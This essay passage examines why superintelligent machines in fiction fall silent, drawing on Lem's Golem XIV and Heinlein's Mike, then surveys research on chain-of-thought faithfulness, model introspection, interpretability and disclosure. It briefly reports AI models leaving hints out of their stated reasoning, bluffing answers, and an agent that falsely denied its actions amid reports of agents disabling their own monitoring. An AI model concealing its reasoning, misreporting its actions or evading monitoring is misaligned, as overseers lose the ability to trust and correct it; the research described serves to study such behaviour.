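The same test gives different results for the three machines. Golem comes closest to passing it. It talked to people for six years and, on Popp's reading, said goodbye and reassured them that they would be safe before it left. Popp also says that the lecture describes dealing with humanity as a "conversation with a child", and that a handful of people experienced Golem's departure as "outright intellectual orphanhood". But leaving after such a reassurance is rather different from never answering at all.

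Mike fails the test, which weakens the theory that it is playing dumb. Even if Mike had a good reason to hide from the government, it could have whispered one word to Mannie, who had already kept its existence secret throughout the revolt. Mike was fond of him and used to be lonely, so complete silence is much less likely if Mike is still conscious and free to speak. The theory's supporters would have to add that Mike thought even one word was too risky. Another suggestion avoids this difficulty by supposing that Mike may be willing to talk but unable to. The conspirators had a program that would let one of them lock the others out, and Prof, their leader, may have used it before he died on the day of victory.

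Annie never reassures anyone. This is strong evidence against the idea that Annie is fond of people and able to tell them so, but not against Annie being indifferent to them.

### Opening up the machine

Schellenberg's first premise has no equivalent for machines, because his God is perfectly loving by definition, while a superintelligence could have almost any attitude to people. This also makes Wykstra's reply much less comforting. A child can reasonably trust that a good parent has a good reason for doing something inexplicable, but a stranger's hidden reason could just as well be bad. Listeners who do not know what a machine wants should not assume that it keeps secrets for their benefit.

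People have one advantage over theologians because they built the machine. They can look inside it, read its records, replace parts, restart it to see what happens, and compare it with similar machines. In Lem's book, Golem XII and Supermaster had both refused to do military work before Annie went silent, so the Pentagon should have suspected that Annie was refusing too before it suspected sabotage.

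Golem grants that creatures can study the body of a mind they do not understand and learn something about that mind. It compares itself and its listeners to clever bacteria in a philosopher's blood. They see neither the philosopher nor his thoughts, but they know about the chemistry of his tissues and will eventually discover from the decay of his body that he is mortal. Similarly, engineers might be able to tell that a machine is dead without understanding any of its thoughts.

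Inspection works best when people know what they are looking for. Golem says that some nebulae, clouds of gas and dust in space, look in photographs like brain tissue enlarged a trillion times, but that this proves nothing because they may not be thinking at all. People who opened a machine far more intelligent than themselves might have the same trouble telling whether it was thinking or malfunctioning.

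People can also lose the ability to inspect the machine. Once Golem was complete, nobody had the right to go inside, and Golem ran everything there. By the time it stopped talking, people had let it control most of what they could have checked. They might have learned much more from an inspection in the first hour than from the one that took a month to arrange.

### When silence is bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that silence can be very informative. *Silence is Safest* (2018), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains how the argument applies to companies that can choose whether to reveal what they know about themselves.

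Suppose ten companies each have a different mark from 1 to 10 that they can prove to investors. The company with a 10 will reveal it. Investors then know that a silent company has a 9 at most, so the company with a 9 does better by revealing its mark than by letting them group it with the lower ones. The company with an 8 then has the same reason to speak, and so on down to the company with a 2. Only the company with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking, and investors can work out its mark from its silence.

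The result changes if speaking reduces the speaker's payoff. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and proving it reduces the payoff by *c*, measured on the same scale.

1. Only the better speakers will find it worth paying. Call the quality of one who is exactly undecided *t*.
2. Everyone below *t* stays silent. Listeners cannot tell them apart, so they value each at the average, which is *t*/2.
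3. The undecided speaker would get *t* − *c* by speaking and *t*/2 by staying silent. These must be equal, so *t* = 2*c*.

If *c* is 0.1, everyone with a quality below 0.2 stays silent, and listeners value them at 0.1. A speaker with a quality of 0.15 would be left with only 0.05 if it proved its quality, so it accepts the unfairly low valuation. As *c* falls towards zero, nearly everyone speaks. Once *c* reaches a half, nobody gains by speaking, and listeners learn nothing from silence.

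A superintelligence can talk with very little effort, so if the argument applies to one, listeners should take its silence as a very bad sign. For instance, a machine that wanted people to think it brilliant would quickly show them something brilliant, so if it showed them nothing, they could infer that it probably had nothing brilliant to show.

That conclusion depends on the machine being able to prove what it knows. Proof is often possible in mathematics, if only by a zero-knowledge proof, but it is much harder for a claim such as "I mean you no harm". Listeners must also be sure that the machine has something to reveal. Otherwise it may be silent because it is ignorant, and they have less reason to hold its silence against it.

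The machine must also know what its audience wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's article is about companies that do not know this and may find silence the safest choice. For example, a company might be unsure whether news of high profits will please its investors more than it angers its customers. Asimov's robot Herbie fell silent in front of Bogert and Lanning for a similar reason.

Investors may be reassured when a company says nothing, because companies that fear lawsuits for hiding problems have a reason to announce bad news early. People could similarly agree with a machine in advance that it will report any fault, or that it will send a short signal every day while all is well. A missing daily signal would then suggest that something was wrong. Creve could have asked Golem for such a signal during its six years at MIT, though it would only have helped if Golem had kept to the arrangement.

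Above all, the machine must care what people believe about it. Golem had some reason to care while it still depended on them for money, but even then it did not have to explain much. It asked for a thick new dome to keep out cosmic rays, and the money came quickly even though Golem never made clear how the rays would harm it. People who hope to benefit from a machine do not treat its silence as bad news, and Popp thinks the dome was paid for quickly because the Pentagon still hoped to get some use out of both machines.

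If Popp is right that Annie takes no interest in people, it would be silent whether it were the greatest mind on Earth or had nothing worth saying. Its silence is therefore no reason to think better or worse of its mind.

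## How far today's AI systems can explain themselves

Golem tells its audience that it can see everything in itself. Real AI systems seem to know much less about themselves, and a machine cannot withhold reasons it does not know.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That description probably came from explanations of addition in its training text. The model was not withholding anything, because it could add without being able to describe accurately how it did so.

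### What written reasoning leaves out

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. Many such models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. If that text faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer, people could read it to learn the model's reasons.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints:

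1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and noted its answer, say B.
2. They asked again, but added a hint that pointed to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model switched to D, the hint had probably changed its answer.
4. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether AI models' written reasoning mentions the hints they use to answer questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25 per cent of cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

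*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on twelve models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer 10,276 times, or in about 29 per cent of the runs with a hint. When a hint changed its answer, a newer DeepSeek model acknowledged the hint 89.9 per cent of the time, while ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest scorer, did so 39.7 per cent of the time. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

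Low scores are therefore not inevitable, but the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. When Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. The models Young tested acknowledged only 35.5 per cent of the hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions misleading hints more often because they conflict with its own working and it has to resolve the conflict.

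In the result that looks most like withholding, a keyword search found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognize the hint's influence and then systematically suppress it. "Suppress" may be too strong, because a final answer is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, people who read only the answer will usually miss the hint.

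*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose an anonymous tip leads a detective to a suspect, whose fingerprints then match those at the scene. A report that cites only the fingerprints is incomplete, but it gives a real reason for the arrest. Similarly, the professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider D and find a good argument for it. The paper's experiments used three fairly small models, so they do not show how often this happens in larger ones.

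People would not do very well on this test either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. They did not know why they had chosen as they did, so they were not withholding the reason.

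### Planted thoughts

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to change something inside a model and ask whether it notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers can find the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept by comparing the model's activity on two texts. For example, the difference between its activity on a text in capital letters and on the same text in lower case is roughly the pattern for "all caps". After warning the model that they might do so, they add that pattern to its activity during an unrelated conversation and ask whether it detects an injected thought.

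Claude sometimes said it noticed an injected concept and named it correctly. With the best settings, this happened in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported the injection before it had written anything about shouting, so it must have detected the change internally rather than guessed it from reading its own words. The researchers warn that the rest of its answer, such as its description of how the thought felt, may still be invented.

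A model that always said yes would be scored as detecting every injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore injects nothing in half of the trials and separately checks whether the model names the right word.

The most interesting result on withholding comes from *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers injected concepts into Qwen-32B, which normally denied that anything had happened. They then used a technique that shows which words each layer of the network favours. The middle layers showed clear signs of the injection, but the signal faded in the last few layers, just before the model produced its answer.

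When the researchers gave the model a document beforehand arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts they had used. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, out of the roughly 3.2 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts.

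Qwen said there was no injection, although its middle layers contained a signal of one. That signal is not good evidence that the model was aware of the injection or chose to withhold what it had detected. The document's effect suggests that the model may have learned a general habit of denying that it can examine its own internal states. A machine can therefore be wrong about itself even when it sincerely says it has noticed nothing.

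Even the successful results show models detecting one planted word only occasionally. That is far easier than knowing how they add numbers, and much easier than having nothing about themselves hidden from them, which is what Golem claims.

### Opacity that nobody chose

A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple units called neurons that pass numbers to one another. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results, and sends on a number that depends on the total. Training gradually adjusts billions of these weights to improve the model's predictions. Programmers don't write rules for addition or for taking hints. Training produces some way of doing both, which researchers then have to reconstruct from outside.

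Engineers can read every weight in an AI model, so nothing in it is secret in the ordinary sense. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues, who had likened interpreting a model to turning a compiled program back into code that a person can read.

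Neural networks would be easier to explain if each neuron had one recognizable job, but until recently most researchers thought that few did. A well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

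In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the evidence, including some he had helped to find. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). When he retrained InceptionV1 with some ordinary design improvements, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

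He also finds language models much easier to understand than he used to. Counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in an older model were interpretable. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with a single idea and expanded from it. One of them first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

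Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other groups have reached similar conclusions in different ways. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's work using neurons instead of the specially learned units they had been using, without needing a larger number.

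In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what activates each neuron in a model and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

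Several researchers think Cammarata claims too much. According to Newsroom America's summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much.

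Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Someone could know the job title of every employee at a bank and still not know why the bank refused a particular loan. Similarly, to explain a model's decision, people have to know how thousands of neurons together produced it, as well as what each one does.

Fully explaining how a model chose a word may get harder as models grow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons available for each word in one model, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error for 23 models of different sizes. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9 per cent of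 its neurons for each word or part of a word, and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has far more of them. A full account of how it chose one word would therefore be much longer, even if every neuron had a clear label.

People can already examine a model's neurons to find things that the model does not report. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that developers had trained to forget hazardous information. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model answers as if it lacked the facts, though they are still in its weights. It did not choose this and may be unable to notice it, so the developers are the ones withholding the facts, perhaps without realizing that the model still has them.

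### Refusing out loud

Golem could break off a session whenever it liked, but companies sell today's models as assistants and train them to answer. Much of this training rewards a model for a correct solution or for an answer that people rate as helpful, and gives it nothing for staying silent. A model trained this way is more likely to say too much than too little. It may even gain by bluffing, since on a test with four options and no penalty for mistakes, a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, while "I don't know" earns none.

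The companies' published rules also favour openness. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. A third, minimizing harm, sometimes requires the model to refuse a request.

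A model that follows these rules may decline to explain how to make a poison, but it should not pretend that it has never heard of the poison. Someone who is openly refused knows that there is a boundary and can ask why, look elsewhere or complain to OpenAI. They would have no reason to do any of this after a false "I don't know". An open refusal does not prove that the model knows the answer, however, since its recipe might have been wrong.

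It is harder to say who is withholding information when a model refuses. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them, which makes the model look like the robot in *The City and the Stars*, silent on its master's orders. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company also wants its models to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. If a model refuses in such a case, the decision is at least partly its own.

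The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), finds the revised Model Spec similar to the old version in both philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. A model's own judgement would matter most in those cases.

A company's published rules describe what it wants from its models, and a model that only pretended to cooperate could appear to follow them. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks on its own, falsely denied something it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

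### People who keep a machine's discoveries secret

In the clearest current case of withholding, people found knowledge with the help of machines and are keeping it from other people. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The mathematics itself is at fault, so the weaknesses were there from the start, though the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

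The companies told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They therefore meet all four conditions for withholding. Nothing in the statement suggests that the models tried to withhold anything.

In most of the stories, including Asimov's about the Machines, the machine decides what people may know. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best reason for silence, which is that the knowledge is dangerous, but they have admitted that they are withholding something and told people how to protect themselves. They urge everyone to switch to the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not have the weaknesses. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the companies now plan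 to switch in 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

Outsiders cannot check the findings from the statement alone. But if one of the weaknesses is serious enough to let someone read an encrypted message, the companies could prove that they have found it without revealing the method, as with a zero-knowledge proof. A sceptic could encrypt a random number and ask the companies what it was, and a few correct answers would be convincing.

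Both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If the safeguards work, the models will refuse such requests because people decided they should.

They may not be able to keep the secret for long. According to the statement, laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. It also cites Shafi Goldwasser, a co-inventor of the zero-knowledge proof, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. When Golem fell silent, nobody else could tell people what it had kept back, but another laboratory's model could find these weaknesses at any time.

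## What fiction can show about superintelligence

Anthropic and OpenAI really do have the findings they are keeping secret. Nothing like that lies behind Golem's silence, because Lem did not know what a superintelligence would know and could not have let it say more. Anyone who writes about such a machine has the same difficulty, which may explain why silent machines are so common in stories:

1. Authors can write down only thoughts that they, or people they can consult, have had.
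2. A superintelligence's most impressive thoughts would be ones no human has had.
3. So no author can put those thoughts on the page.
4. If the machine makes only ordinary remarks, readers will doubt that it is so clever.
5. So authors have a strong reason to make it leave, fall silent or speak in riddles.

### Campbell's letter

John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, gave the best-known short version of this argument in a rejection letter to Vernor Vinge. Vinge (2001) recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that in 1962 he planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He first wrote about a chimpanzee from the plot's earlier experiments, and Campbell bought that story, "Bookworm, Run!". Vinge never wrote the sequel about the man, but he once tried something similar, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't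 write this story. Neither can anyone else."

*YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a page on zhurnaly.com, gives a catchier version, in which Campbell says, "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" Vinge's wording is the better one to use because he received the letter, but he quotes only the opening, and he published it thirty years after Campbell's death.

"Bookworm, Run!" already avoids the problem. Norman, a chimpanzee, accidentally gains access to all the US government's files and realizes that the Soviet Union has more spies nearby than anyone suspects. Vinge gives a few of Norman's reasons but mostly presents the idea as a hunch. The story ends as a general realizes that he will have to let scientists try the technique on a human.

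Vinge took Campbell's letter as advice to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to write about them as children or in disguise. He adds that a writer could make them senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* did. None of these approaches requires the author to show the character's mind at full strength. Vinge's 1993 essay on the Singularity applies much the same limit to forecasting.

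### What the limit does not explain

Authors can make a character seem much cleverer than themselves. A writer who spends a forty-hour week on a reply that takes two seconds to say has had 72,000 times as long as the character. Five or six weeks per reply would make up for Golem's 400,000-fold speed advantage. Authors also decide what happens, so they can make any prediction come true, but they cannot invent a real discovery on demand.

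That limits what people can discover, not what they can understand. A novelist in 1850 could not have written a lecture on relativity, but a patient reader at the time could probably have learned from one. Similarly, no novelist could have made up Claude's five-page solution to the invariant subspace problem, yet specialists could read it when it appeared. When a fictional machine says its thoughts are beyond us, the reason may only be that the author hasn't thought of them. The stories therefore give almost no support to cognitive closure.

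Writers can also work within the limit without making a machine silent. Banks's Minds talk constantly, but he leaves out their deepest thoughts. Some machines may leave because the plot requires it. If Mike had still been talking at the end of *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the Moon's new government could have asked Mike to solve most of its problems.

### How Lem gets round it

Lem ignores the advice to keep such a character offstage and has Golem lecture at length. The general's introduction to the book describes the difficulty well. Golem's builders knew that a lesser intellect could not simply put together a greater one, any more than Baron Munchausen could pull himself out of a swamp by his own hair, so they made an embryo that would develop by itself. An author can't do this, because a character doesn't develop without the author.

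Lem has other people report much of Golem's brilliance. In the foreword, Creve says that Golem predicted the achievements of several young, unknown scientists with uncanny accuracy, and that in its first months at MIT it publicly demolished well-known authorities by asking leading questions. Lem includes none of the questions, and Creve quotes only one prediction, that Vroedel would "become a computer", which doesn't specify what Vroedel would discover.

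In the afterword, Lem shows effects without explaining them. The terrorists' trucks break down and the electricity meters jump, and nobody finds out how. Readers can believe something powerful was at work without Lem having to know how it worked.

Lem also uses a lesser machine to describe a greater one. Creve writes that Honest Annie is the only creature that seems to impress Golem, and in the last lecture Golem places Annie a whole zone above itself. Readers who respect Golem will tend to respect whatever baffles it, so he can suggest a still greater mind without writing any dialogue for it.

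In "A History of Bitic Literature", Lem explains why people don't build more machines to interpret for them. The piece, in the same volume as Golem's lectures, introduces an imaginary study of texts by machines. The study's scholars explain that an interpreting machine would have to grow exponentially as the texts became harder, so it would eventually be no help. Lem gives samples from the earliest period, when machines wrongly decided that "horseman" meant a centaur and "piglet" a filthy rooming house. He doesn't have to write samples from the latest period because it is beyond human understanding.

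Finally, Lem uses a narrator who does not understand Golem, so Lem never has to supply the lesson that would have enlightened him. The young narrator of *The Magellan Nebula*, one of the early novels that Jarzębski finds didactic, learns about the future along with the reader. Creve is a pupil too, but he ends his foreword by admitting that people are as far from understanding Golem as they were when it came into existence.

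Introductions to nonexistent books suit these methods well because a writer can use them to praise a work that nobody has to write. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* places such pieces "at the borderland of fiction and treatise". In his preface to the volume, Lem tells readers he will make them "a solemn promise with no intention of keeping it".

Lem's best protection is Creve's claim that Golem, like a careful elephant, limits itself to what its listeners can understand. A brilliant passage in the lectures then confirms that Golem is superior, and an ordinary one can be explained as consideration for its listeners, so nothing Lem wrote could count against Golem's intelligence. Golem's argument for silence excuses Lem in the same way, which is a reason to suspect that he found it convenient, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

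### Stories as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, warns against drawing conclusions about real AI from films and novels. He had found that people often responded to the subject by mentioning *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* or Asimov's robots. He objects that they treat a film as a historical case, as if its events had happened on another planet and might happen again here, though he does not accuse them of believing the stories.

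Fiction can mislead about superintelligence because authors choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more likely than a heroic victory over an army of robots.

An author also has to choose one version of events and cannot say "I don't know". Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea of a story that keeps its options open, with a hero whose weapon has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus. In a real story the hero has a sword, and readers forget how many other possibilities there were.

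Yudkowsky calls the detailed plot of *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition, which makes it one of about 10³⁰ possibilities. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these down to four, and only then would it make sense to ask whether this particular plot will come true. People who start with the film ask that question after skipping nearly all of the evidence-gathering.

Golem's story is also much less likely than any one of its parts. A war computer turns to philosophy, loses interest in power, agrees to lecture, rebuilds itself, and then leaves without explanation. Even if each step had an even chance of following the ones before it, which is a generous guess, the whole sequence would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening.

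Yudkowsky admits to making a similar mistake. During a discussion of brain–computer links, someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who has advanced technology but does not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending a person who did not exist. Readers who argue about whether Mike is dead or hiding can easily make the same mistake. They can ask which answer fits the novel better, but if Heinlein did not decide what happened to Mike, there is nothing more to find out.

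An author's choices can be evidence of what the author expects, so Yudkowsky gives them some weight. But Lem had a good reason to end with silence regardless of what he expected real machines to do. Ten more novels with silent machines would add little evidence, because their authors had the same reason.

### What a thought experiment can do

Stories can be useful without being evidence. In *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight*, Wei Dai (2010) replies to Yudkowsky that fiction can give people insight, often by suggesting a possibility they had not considered but should take seriously. People have limited time and imagination, so they miss possibilities that a perfect reasoner would already have thought of. One commenter on the post compares this use of fiction to thought experiments in physics, which also describe situations that nobody has set up.

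A famous example is Galileo's argument against the belief that heavier stones fall faster. If someone ties a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the two together weigh more than the heavy stone alone, so they should also fall faster than it does. Without dropping anything, Galileo could show that the belief led to contradictory predictions.

Another of Wei Dai's commenters prefers serious analysis of the future to storytelling, and contrasts *The Terminator* with the machine that makes paper clips. The paper clip machine is also imaginary, but its description includes only the details needed for the argument. The story of Golem includes a general, a budget and a sense of humour, so readers have to work out which details matter.

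A thought experiment can also show that two things are compatible, but only if the author spells them out. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. A novelist could still write that a character did it, and readers would follow the story without difficulty.

Lem describes Golem's behaviour in detail. It is extremely intelligent, curious and able to talk to people, but has no wish to serve or rule them. These traits are consistent enough to refute the claim that a superior mind would have to do one or the other. But Lem can't describe the knowledge that people are unable to grasp, so *Golem XIV* is no more evidence that such knowledge is possible than a novel whose heroine squares the circle is evidence that it can be done.

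Officials in Lem's book also make a hidden assumption that later, cleverer machines will be as reliable as the one they have tested. In 2019 the government has a machine called Ethor Bis, built to have "unimpeachable morals", and no test can change its values. When the first Golem starts work the following year, nobody protests. Engineers can check whether they are making the same assumption about a real machine, however unlikely the rest of Lem's story is.

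### What Lem argues and what he only stages

Lem had opinions of his own about some of what Golem says. In a comment on Lem.pl, he says that many aspects of its views on the "accidental creation of man" are his, only expressed "with more emphasis and pathos". Golem sets out these views in its first lecture:

1. Bodies exist to pass on the genetic code.
2. Natural selection removes bodies that fail to do this, but it does not otherwise care how well they work.
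3. Copying errors accumulate, and bodies become more complicated without becoming better designed.
4. Complicated bodies need a brain to hold them together, and in one line of apes the brain grew into human intelligence.
5. So nobody planned human beings, and they are not the high point of a process of improvement.

Golem's favourite example is that algae live directly on sunlight, while an eagle has to eat mice that have eaten plants. Readers can judge this argument by what they know of biology. The argument would be just as good or bad if Lem had published it as an essay under his own name.

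Golem says that humans might never have existed in their present form, but that some species was almost certain to become intelligent eventually, because a system that runs for long enough passes through all its possible states. This is a poor argument, because evolution could never try every possible DNA sequence. A stretch only 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ of them, roughly ten billion times the number of atoms in the Earth. Intelligence may still have been likely for some other reason. Golem could be simplifying for its audience, but the more natural explanation is that a human wrote the argument.

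Lem does not argue for the zones of silence in the same way. Golem mentions a proof about them, but Lem does not supply it, and the crossings that Golem and Annie make happen only in the story. Readers can test what Golem says about translation against their own experience of explaining things, but Golem's position above them is simply a premise of the book. Lem's comment leaves open whether he believed any of this.

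Lem does reject Golem's opinion that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant, saying that "of course" he does not agree. Although he imagined Golem as a mind far above his own, this did not give him access to superior judgement. Golem's views on emotion are what Lem thought a mind without feelings might say.

Nobody in the book argues against Golem at length on this point, but Lem gives readers a reason to doubt it. Creve, who is fond of Golem, notices that it tries to ignore any sign of affection. Although Golem is good at predicting people, Creve writes, it "appears simply helpless" when someone shows attachment to it.
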